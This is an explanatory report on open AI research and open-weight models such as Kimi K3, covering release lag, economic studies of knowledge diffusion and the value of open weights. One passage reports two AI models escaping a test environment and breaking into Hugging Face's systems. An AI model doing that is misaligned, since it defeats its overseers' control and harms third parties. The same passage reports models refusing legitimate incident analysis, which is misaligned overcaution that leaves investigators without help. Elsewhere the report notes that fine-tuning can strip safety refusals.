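# Open AI research and open-weight models: how they spread knowledge, and what they give to adversaries

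## What is shared when AI work is released openly?

Open AI research is work on artificial intelligence that its makers let anyone read, run or build on. It includes a university group's paper about a new training method and a finished model that a company puts online for download. In both cases other people can use the work without repeating it, which can speed up science and industry in the country where the work began. The work can also help competing governments and people who mean harm, because much of AI is dual-use, meaning that it has civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws helps engineers fix them and criminals exploit them.

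People use the word "open" loosely in this field. A developer can share ideas, code, training data, a model's weights, or access to a running model, and each lets a recipient do different things. Kimi K3, a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, is a good example because Moonshot shared all but one of these.

### The parts of a model

Researchers share ideas through papers and talks. Moonshot described K3 in a 47-page technical report. It covers architecture, data, training, serving and evaluation, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by the blogger codepointer. A report like this lets a competent reader re-create the design. Someone soon did so in a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, also titled *Kimi K3*, which implements the architecture from the paper alone and can run a version with 20 million parameters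 (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a laptop. The real K3 has 2.8 trillion, 140,000 times as many. The repository does not cover training at that scale, so its users get K3's design but nothing that K3 learned in training.

Published code saves engineering time. Moonshot published the software that speeds up K3's attention mechanism (the component that picks out which earlier parts of a text matter), the software that passes data between chips during training, and the sandboxes in which the model practised tasks. A laboratory with its own data and computing cluster can use all of this immediately, but it is of little use to anyone else.

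Training data is the text and images from which a model learns. Moonshot published its method for collecting K3's training data but not the datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026), which offers K3 on its own service, lists the size, collection and labelling of the data as "undisclosed". Outsiders therefore cannot check what K3 was trained on or rebuild the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that reproducing a model from scratch takes both the training code and the data.

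Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which is the most expensive step in making it. Anyone who has them can run the model, or fine-tune it by training it further on new examples, without knowing how it was made. Moonshot posted K3's weights on 27 July, eleven days after announcing the model. The files total 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

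Hosted access requires the least from the recipient, who sends text to somebody else's computers and gets an answer back. Moonshot sold this from the first day, at $3 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $15 per million output tokens. The user never receives the weights, but can still collect the model's answers and train another model on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this distillation and describes it as a "student" model imitating the outputs of a "teacher".

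An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if its developer keeps everything else secret. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner. "Open source" should mean more than open weights. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term for models released with their weights, training data and code. Few well-known releases would meet that definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for. Moonshot accurately calls K3 "open weight".

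### Why knowledge spreads, and why it spreads unevenly

Unlike a chip, which can only be in one data centre at a time, a published method or a set of weights can be used in a thousand places at once without leaving less for anyone. Economists call such goods nonrival. This property makes knowledge diffusion, the spread of methods, tools and skills from their creators to others, so valuable, because a discovery only has to be made once for all of society to use it. It also means that a developer who publishes work to help friends makes it available to everyone else.

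Some knowledge is never written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell, and scholars call this unwritten know-how tacit knowledge. In a classic 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded from published information alone; the ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Training a large model plausibly involves a good deal of tacit knowledge too. A technical report describes the run that worked, but has less on the data mixtures that worked poorly or how an engineer recognises early that a costly run is going wrong. That knowledge spreads mostly when people move between organisations.

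Even written knowledge is useful only to those able to apply it. In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this ability absorptive capacity. They argued that a firm's own research produces inventions and also helps the firm exploit the inventions of others. In AI, the term must cover computing power as well as skill and organisation.

K3 is free to download but needs a lot of hardware to run. The model consists largely of 896 sub-networks called experts, of which only 16 work on any one token. This reduces computation but not storage, since any expert may be needed next and all of them must be kept available. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, which are specialised AI chips, linked so that they can exchange data very fast. That number is recommended for efficiency, and K3 can run on fewer chips; NVIDIA tested it on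 eight of its GB300s. Even eight are far out of reach for a household, since the weights alone would take up about 195 gigabytes on each chip. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a study of when restricting a model slows its would-be users, Commey (2026) concludes that a "downloadable" model is still far from "usable" for anyone without such machines. Hardware requirements vary greatly between models. The larger version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller needs 16 gigabytes of memory.

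Most individuals lack the hardware to run K3 privately, but they can still use it through companies that host it. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

### What a developer gives up with the weights

After releasing a closed model, a developer can still update safety filters, revoke a customer's access, watch for suspicious patterns of use, or shut the system down, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. These measures all depend on the model running on computers that the developer or a partner controls. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, they can run copies on machines the developer cannot monitor and pass them on to others. Moonshot released a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in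 November, but it cannot replace the copies of K3 already in circulation or find out who holds them.

Safeguards inside the model are a weak substitute. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the recipient can change the weights that produce those refusals. Özcan and colleagues write that users can remove this behaviour by fine-tuning, at minimal cost and effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken it by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. Licences mainly restrain people who worry about being sued. K3's licence requires large companies that sell hosted access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, and a large cloud business will presumably comply. Meta, the American company behind the Llama models, prohibited military use in its licence terms, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese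 military users used the models anyway.

Closed models are not fully secure either. Users find ways around hosted safeguards, and if a thief copied a closed model's weights, the developer could not recall them. Security officials worry that developers lose control of openly released models, but many legitimate users want exactly that. A hospital that runs its own copy does not have to send patients' records to an outside company, and no supplier can withdraw or alter the model the hospital depends on.

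### Two security worries

Arguments about openness often conflate two fears. One is that a rival state, meaning a government that competes strategically with the country where the work was done, will use published work to catch up. The other is that an opportunistic attacker, meaning a person or group that could not build or steal a capable model, will misuse a freely available one, for instance to write malicious software.

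States and opportunists want different things. A state that hopes to build the next generation of models already has engineers and data centres, so it has most to gain from methods, code and experienced researchers. It can also use released weights as a starting point and study them. An opportunist has no use for a paper on how chips should exchange data during training, but may benefit greatly from a small model that runs on a laptop and no longer refuses any request.

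They also differ in what they could do without a release. Commey observes that a state agency, a well-funded competitor or an organised criminal group may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign release. Where such substitutes are plentiful, withholding a model at best delays these groups from getting a similar capability. Opportunists mostly lack substitutes, so a public release can give them nearly all of the capability at once. But default safeguards that a state's engineers would remove may still deter a casual user.

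For both rival states and amateurs, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The same release can add little risk from a rival state and a lot from amateurs, or the reverse, so evidence about one group is of very little use in judging the other. The line between the groups is not always clear. Commey's criminal group belongs with the states because of its resources, and Zhang would grade adversaries on six attributes, including money, infrastructure and how long they are prepared to wait.

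### Who releases what, and how far behind it is

In late 2026 the best models are closed. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are available only as services. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* ("Comparison of open-weight models"), a page by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 at the top, followed by models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The leading American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights appeared on 1 December. Fully open models come mainly from non-profit and public bodies, such as the research institute Ai2 and a Swiss consortium that trained its model on public supercomputers. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are between open-weight and fully open, because NVIDIA publishes much of their training data but withholds some. Several companies release the weights of some models and keep others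 closed. OpenAI has released gpt-oss, and Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but offers others, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

The usual measure of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is the release lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which combines many tests into one score that stays comparable over the years. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days since any publicly available closed model first scored at least as high.

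Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, about three months, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Ergo, which scores 323, was 177 days behind, or about six months. Earlier releases show no steady trend. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. These figures measure past lags and don't indicate when an open-weight model will reach 368, the score of Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on 3 December.

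Other methods give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI compared the best open-weight and closed models on every day from January to late May 2026. It found an average lag of four months if an open-weight model counts as having caught up when the closed one is not significantly better, and six months if the open-weight model's estimated score must be strictly higher. The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks that postdates DeepSeek-R1, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train towards. The lag can also vary by skill, and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that it was four to seven months for cyber skills. All these comparisons measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Leading laboratories may have had equally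 good models for some time before that, so a rival state that relies on open weights could be further behind them than any of these figures suggest.

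## Does publishing research speed up the country that publishes it?

A published paper reaches a country's rivals on the same day as it reaches the country's own firms. The argument that the publishing country still benefits more than its rivals has several steps, and only some of them favour that country.

### How publishing could help at home

Most new methods alter or combine older ones, so researchers who can see more of the existing work have more to build on and waste less effort repeating it.

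Publication exposes errors too. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published formulas for how language models improve with size and training data. The formulas implied that developers should use most of any extra computing power to make models larger, and many did. Two years later a team at DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory, trained more than 400 models to check, and found that training data should grow as fast as model size. Most large models of the time were too big for the amount of data they were trained on. OpenAI might have found the mistake itself eventually, but outsiders could check the formulas only because they were public.

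Published research can benefit anyone with the necessary skill and equipment, wherever they live. Those who argue that the publishing country gains more usually point to recruitment and geography. Many scientists want to publish. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists had received and found that employers who let them publish offered lower pay, which suggests that biologists will accept less money for that freedom. A country with open laboratories may therefore attract good people more easily. Geography matters because tacit knowledge should first reach people who can meet the researchers or hire them.

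### What happened when access changed

All of this is hard to test by comparing open research with secret research, because people choose what to share and the two kinds differ from the start. Economists have instead looked for cases where an outside event opened or closed access to some research but did not change access to similar research.

The First World War drastically reduced the exchange of research between the Allied countries and the Central Powers. Scientists on the two sides received each other's journals late and stopped meeting at conferences, and after the war the Allied side boycotted German and Austrian scientists. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures the effects using 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to work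 from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers showed no comparable drop, which suggests that scientists did not know about the newer papers, rather than leaving them out from spite.

To measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists whose fields had relied on the best research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists whose fields had relied on the best research from home, such as American biologists. The estimates imply that the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers in top journals after 1914, relative to the biologists. A world war disrupts science in other ways too, but the result held after the researchers allowed for separate trends in each field within each camp, checked more than 6,500 obituaries for unequal death rates, and tried leaving out the chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons. The more productive half of scientists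 lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as the less productive half, which fits the idea of absorptive capacity.

The study shows what scientists lose when they cannot read other people's research. A country that withholds its own research suffers that loss only if other countries retaliate by withholding theirs. From Germany's point of view, the finding is an argument for secrecy, since American biochemists had evidently been benefiting from German papers.

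The American government's secrecy programme in the Second World War offers more direct evidence. Between 1940 and 1945 the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications kept secret, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber, and it lifted nearly all the remaining orders in November 1945. Officials had picked out the more important inventions, so Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this common end date to separate the effect of secrecy from that of importance. An application from 1940 could stay secret for years, while one from 1945 was released about as soon as it would have been anyway. Gross therefore compared secret patents with public ones from the same technical class and year, and measured how the gap in later citations changed over the course of the war.

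Among firms with no contract from the government's wartime research office, a secret patent from 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to attract a later citation than one from 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such pattern. Neither did the patents of government contractors, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to share secret work with trusted suppliers. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions three or four years later, so secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on work without permanently suppressing the original ideas. Firms that had many applications sealed also tended to abandon the affected fields. This effect was strongest among small firms and lasted until at least 1960.

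Hidden knowledge may not explain all of this. A secrecy order also suspended the firm's patent and could keep its product off the market, so some inventors may have given up because they could no longer make money. The programme does appear to have kept knowledge from spreading, since new technical words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945. Gross has no direct evidence of what Germany or Japan failed to learn, but his results do not support the view that secrecy does harm and achieves nothing.

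Much milder restrictions can also slow research. In 2001 the private company Celera released a draft of the human genome, including 1,682 genes that the public Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at the data and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but a firm that wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. These terms applied to each gene until the public project sequenced it, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that between 2001 and 2009 scientists published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene linking it to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

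Part of that gap arose because the public project had targeted some medically promising genes first. To account for this, Williams also followed the same genes before and after Celera's terms lapsed, and compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Publications on the two groups soon converged, but knowledge about the later group stayed roughly a year behind. Across her tests, the restrictions reduced follow-on research and products by about 20 to 30%. Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera, because its competition may have sped up the public project.

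Removing restrictions on research tools seems to increase the research that builds on them. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two methods of engineering laboratory mice. Academics had to obtain costly licences and report to DuPont every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999 DuPont reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) counted citations to the papers that had introduced 130 of these mice, and to about 2,000 papers on mice that the agreements did not affect. Annual citations to the papers on the newly accessible mice rose by 30% relative to the others.

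Newcomers did most of the extra work. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, while those by earlier users rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. The newcomers also took the mice into new subjects, judging by the keywords of their papers. In the published version of *Of Mice and Academics*, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, although people often defend patents as necessary to motivate inventors. The sample is lopsided, with only 28 Cre-lox mice, and mostly covers university science.

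Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, was the research arm of the Bell System, America's telephone monopoly. To settle an antitrust case in 1956, Bell agreed to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalties. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared these patents with others of the same year, technical class and earlier citation record. Over the next five years, other companies' inventions building on Bell's patents increased by 17% relative to the matched group. The rise was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and only about 6% among large, old companies. There was no rise in telephone equipment, which Watzinger and colleagues attribute to Bell's continued control of the market. Its operating companies bought their equipment from its own factories, so rivals could use the patents but had nobody to sell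 to.

Bell's patents were public documents long before 1956, the mice had appeared in journals, and anyone could inspect Celera's data. What changed in those three cases was the right to use knowledge or the cost of using it. Only the two wartime studies concern knowledge that people could not see. For AI, Celera and Bell are therefore better guides to the effect of a restrictive licence than to that of an unpublished paper. Not every barrier does measurable harm. Watzinger and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bhaven Sampat and Williams, which found that patents on genes had no effect on follow-on research. Together, the studies make a good case that easier access speeds up later work, by roughly 15 to 30% where there is an effect.

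### Whose gain is it?

None of these economists set out to measure one country's advantage over another. A gain to science in general may not benefit a particular country, and even if it does, it may not improve that country's position relative to a rival. For example, if publication raises the output of a leading country's researchers by 20% and the output of a rival's researchers by 30%, the leading country produces more science but its relative lead shrinks.

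Bell's licensing of the transistor helped both American and foreign companies. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, thought the antitrust case had allowed an independent American chip industry to get started, and he traced the growth of Silicon Valley partly to Bell's liberal licensing. But a small Tokyo company, later renamed Sony, also bought rights to the transistor from Bell's manufacturing subsidiary, and it had a transistor radio on sale by 1955. Within a few years, Japanese manufacturers were selling millions of these radios to Americans. Whether the United States gained overall depends on how one weighs its chip industry against the losses of its radio makers. In any case, the American government was happy to see Japan, an ally, grow richer, though it would have viewed a similar Soviet success differently.

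Publishing research gives the home country an advantage only if knowledge spreads more slowly across borders than within them. In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson tested this using patent citations as evidence of who had learned from whom. They had to account for the clustering of industries. Car patents from Detroit, for example, attract citations from Detroit partly because so many car engineers live there. So they matched each patent that cited an earlier one with a control patent of similar technology and date that did not. The citing patents were more likely than the controls to come from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the original patent, and this pattern faded only slowly.

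Other economists have disputed the result. Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean argued in 2005 that the technical classes used to pick the controls were so broad that a control might have little in common with the original. When they used finer classes, the local effects within the United States vanished, but the national effect remained. In *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, Thompson (2006) compared inventors' own citations with the many added by patent examiners, who have no particular reason to favour an inventor's neighbours. Inventors' citations were 20% more likely than examiners' to match the country of the patent. Within the United States the local advantage faded with time, but national borders remained a barrier.

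In *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers*, Arora, Belenzon and Lee (2017) studied citations that were unlikely to involve any learning from the cited invention. They concluded that local learning may well exist but that patent citations probably do not capture it. There is thus some evidence for a national head start, but it is thin, and the better estimates suggest that the head start is modest. The evidence also comes from patents, whereas AI researchers post most of their papers online, where a reader in Shenzhen gets them as soon as one in San Francisco. If people nearby still have an advantage in AI, it presumably comes from conversation and hiring.

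### Inventing a technology or adopting it

Even a country that learns first may not gain the most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends less on inventing a major technology than on spreading it through the whole economy. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, raise productivity in almost every industry but take decades to do so. Ding thinks they don't fit the usual account, in which a country rises by dominating the new industries of its day and keeping the profits. In his view, the advantage goes to the country with many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology, and with strong links between those engineers and frontier researchers.

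Ding supports this with three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and Britain had some of the best scientists, but the United States became the leading economy. He credits the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across American manufacturing, helped by a broad system for training mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan overtook American firms in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading technological power. But Japan was slower to spread computing through the rest of its economy, and it never overtook the United States.

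If Ding is right, governments worry too much about a rival reading their papers and too little about whether their own manufacturers and hospitals can use the research. Publishing helps with the second problem because it makes learning easier for thousands of firms that will never do research. But under his theory, openness can also backfire, since a rival with plenty of engineers could spread a borrowed technology faster than the country that invented it. In a 2023 article, Ding judged China to be weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. That would make American openness less risky, though China could get better at spreading them.

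Three cases is also a small sample, and the United States had other advantages over Britain and Japan, including its size. The more serious doubt is that the revolutions Ding studied took decades, so a few years' lead in invention hardly mattered. Such a lead could matter a great deal in AI if developers use their best models to build better ones, or if a military advantage requires only a few copies of a system rather than adoption across an economy.

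### The transformer paper

The best-known case of open publication in AI is *Attention Is All You Need*, which eight researchers working at Google posted online in June 2017. It introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Earlier translation systems mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. A transformer compares all the words with each other at once, which lets developers split the training across many chips. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, it scored 28.4 points, over two more than the best earlier systems, after three and a half days of training on eight chips. The team also released its code. Google obtained a US patent on the design in 2019 but has not publicly enforced it.

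Google built the transformer partly on ideas published abroad. The attention mechanism came from a 2014 paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, written at the University of Montreal. The transformer also uses residual connections, shortcuts between layers that make deep networks easier to train, which four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing had published in 2015. Six of the transformer paper's eight authors were born outside the United States, as the journalist Steven Levy reported in *Wired* in 2024. An American company could bring these ideas and people together partly because others had published and partly because foreign researchers wanted to work there.

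Google itself profited from the paper. It published BERT, a transformer that interprets text, in October 2018, and a year later was using it to interpret search queries. But OpenAI made the most of the design at first. It released its first GPT model in June 2018, one year after the paper, and reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022, before Google offered the public a comparable product. All eight authors eventually left Google. Most of them founded companies, including Cohere in Toronto and Sakana AI in Tokyo, and one joined OpenAI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought one of them, Noam Shazeer, back from his start-up. By then, according to *The Washington Post*, Google had become more reluctant to publish. NVIDIA had no part in the paper, but most developers train transformers on its chips, and in October 2025 it became the first company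 worth $5 trillion.

Publishing brought Google mixed results at best. The United States did much better, because most of the companies that benefited early were American. China also benefited, but later. Baidu, the Chinese search company, described a version of BERT adapted to Chinese in April 2019, six months after Google published BERT. Huawei and its partners presented PanGu-α, a Chinese model slightly larger than OpenAI's GPT-3, in April 2021, eleven months after OpenAI described GPT-3. Chinese and American engineers could read about the transformer from the same day in 2017, so access to the design cannot explain these delays. Money, chips and practical experience of training large models probably do. The leading Chinese open-weight models of late 2026 all draw on Google's 2017 transformer paper.

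Nobody can say how AI would have developed if Google had kept the transformer secret. Other researchers were already working on attention and might have found something similar within a year or two. Google was also slow to turn its language models into public products, so secrecy could well have held back the United States along with everyone else. The United States, where the transformer was developed, gained the most at first from its publication in 2017 because it was the country best equipped to use the idea. Few laboratories in China could have trained a model as large as GPT-3 in 2017, but several could start work at once on a paper of equal importance published today.

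## What do open-weight models add to a country's AI progress?

Anyone could read Google's 2017 paper, but only an organisation with a training cluster could use it to build a large language model. An open-weight release gives people the finished model, so hospitals and ten-person start-ups can use one they could not have trained themselves. If Ding is right that countries gain most by spreading a technology through the whole economy, releasing weights may matter more than publishing papers.

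### What people do with the weights

The most obvious saving is the cost of training. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, not counting salaries or earlier experiments. That was cheap for such a capable model, but few start-ups or university departments could have afforded it. Anyone can download V3 for free and pay only for the chips to run it.

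Many users then fine-tune a model on their own data, which costs far less than training one from scratch. By late 2026 developers had made more than 170,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. That figure comes from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Some adapted versions specialise in a profession or in a language that large companies neglect.

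A company that runs its own copy of a model can work offline and get answers faster. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives the examples of electric vehicles and rescue drones, which cannot wait for a reply from a distant data centre. The company also decides what the model may do. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators first tried Anthropic's Claude models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. The investigators then made progress with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

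Some research into how models work internally requires access to their weights. With open models, university researchers can do it without an AI laboratory's permission, and their students learn skills that local companies need. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the benefits of openness, along with independent checks on developers' safety claims. The paper doesn't measure these benefits, and several contributors work for Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in open weights.

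Open weights also let companies compete to host the same model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices and usage on the OpenRouter marketplace from May to September 2025. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to the closed model GPT-5, while 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3. Weighted by usage, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, 87% less than the $1.86 average for closed models.

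It is less clear whether open models also force closed laboratories to cut their prices. Nagle and Yue think open models probably restrain prices, but the price of a given family of models hardly changed during their study. A restrictive licence like K3's may weaken competition between hosts, and most of K3's first hosts matched Moonshot's price.

### A worked example

At the list prices that 凤凰网 quotes, a web design company that generates two billion output tokens a month would pay $100,000 for Claude Fable 5, at $50 per million tokens, or $8,800 for GLM-5.2, at $4.40. Input tokens would be an additional charge. GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in a test of designing single web pages, so the company might not lose quality by choosing it.

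But the company could also choose a cheaper closed model. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 cost $5 per million output tokens in mid-2026 (龙, *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*). If Haiku could do the job, the bill would be $10,000, and switching to GLM-5.2 would save only another $1,200.

A company with some hard tasks might send 90% of its tokens to a cheap model and 10% to Fable 5. That would cost $17,920 with GLM-5.2 as the cheap model and $19,000 with Haiku. Most of the saving comes from not using the best model for everything, and the open weights add a little more. Open weights are worth more if the routine tasks are too hard for Haiku but not for GLM-5.2, because the company would otherwise need a more expensive closed model, such as Claude Opus, which 龙 lists at $25.

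### How much is this worth?

The best-known estimate of open-source software's value comes from *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024) by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. They gathered data on which free packages companies use in their products and websites, measured how much code the packages contain, and estimated what programmers would charge to rewrite it. Rewriting every widely used package once would cost $4.15 billion. If each company had to write its own copy of every package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion. The blogger irvingwb notes in *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) that the second estimate ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, largely because programmers' wages differ so much between countries.

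The $8.8 trillion often quoted as the value of open source assumes that, without free packages, every company would write its own replacements. Companies would instead buy software from a vendor, share the cost of writing it or do without. The Linux Foundation, which promotes open source, sponsored the research, according to Open Path's *Questioning the value of open source software*. The estimate also covers the whole world, so it does not show which countries gain. It is hard to apply to AI because ordinary software costs little to run, while every answer from a large model takes time on expensive chips.

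An earlier study by Nagle is more useful for judging national progress. In 2012 the French government told its agencies to give more weight to open-source options when choosing software. Nagle compared France with other European countries and estimated in 2019 that the policy raised the number of IT start-ups by 9 to 18% a year. Much of the software presumably came from abroad, so France seems to have gained from using open code regardless of who wrote it.

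Nagle and Yue estimated how much users of AI models could save by switching from closed models to open ones. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for instance, scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science against 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at less than a tenth of the price, yet people used GPT-4.1 far more. Switching all such usage to the better open models would have cut average prices by about 70%. Extrapolating to the whole market, they put the saving at $24.8 billion in 2025.

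That is money users did not save. Nagle and Yue also estimated what open models were already saving people, by supposing that each user had to switch to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. Users would have paid an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. The extra cost is this low partly because small closed models were often cheap too.

Both numbers are rough, since OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market and attracts developers who like to compare models. The $24.8 billion figure also assumes that benchmarks measure what customers want. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that many recent improvements in closed models do not show up in public tests, so people who paid more for GPT-4.1 may have had good reasons. But neither figure includes adapted models or the research that open weights make possible, which could be worth more than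 the direct savings.

Developers have moved towards open models since then, so they have probably saved some of the $24.8 billion. Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter averaged about 20% during Nagle and Yue's study, but the investor Tunguz later put it at 69% in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. On Vercel, another platform for developers, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙.

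### Whose models people use

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the fullest comparison between countries, tracking about 1,500 open language models. Between November 2023 and March 2026, Hugging Face recorded 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American models and 163 million of European models. Chinese models overtook American models in the summer of 2025. Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads.

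Other measures also put China ahead, but by varying amounts. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports a count of all models on Hugging Face that gives China a smaller share. In South Korea, a think tank examined 1,845 models that local developers posted between January and August 2026. It found that nearly half were built on Chinese models, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper.

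| Measure | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of all models on Hugging Face (Stan) | Spring 2026 | 41% |
| New South Korean models, by the model they build on (Ma) | January–August 2026 | 49% |
| Downloads of leading language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023–March 2026 | 56% |
| New derivatives of those models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% |
| Tokens from open models on OpenRouter (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | 73% |

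Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves it to 10,000 employees adds one. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads on Hugging Face and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), which summarises another Hugging Face report. China's lead in downloads therefore mostly reflects the popularity of small Qwen models, and models like K3 barely affect it.

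### Do popular models bring influence?

Supporters of open-weight models argue that the models strengthen a country as well as saving its companies money. The most prominent statement of this view is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft, NVIDIA and 23 other organisations published on 24 July 2026. An enlarged version has more than 250 signatories. They argue that American leadership depends less on having the best model than on getting AI into factories, hospitals and farms. In their view, open weights help by lowering costs and freeing customers from dependence on one supplier. They want the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

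Brookings is more concerned with markets abroad. It expects people everywhere to adopt the best open models, wherever they come from, so rules that penalise American releases would let other countries take the lead. It compares this to electric cars, where American tariffs kept Chinese vehicles out of the United States while Chinese manufacturers won customers elsewhere.

Popularity could turn into influence in several ways. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. Engineers who know a model well may also prefer to keep using it, and toolmakers have reason to support the most popular model first. A popular model could then become a standard without any official body adopting it. According to the commission, some design and training methods developed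 by Chinese laboratories are already industry standards. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* adds that people who build on Qwen might buy more from Chinese cloud companies and view China more favorably.

All of this is plausible, but the evidence is about adoption. None of these supporters shows that a country whose models are popular abroad wins more trade, has more say over technical rules or builds better models as a result.

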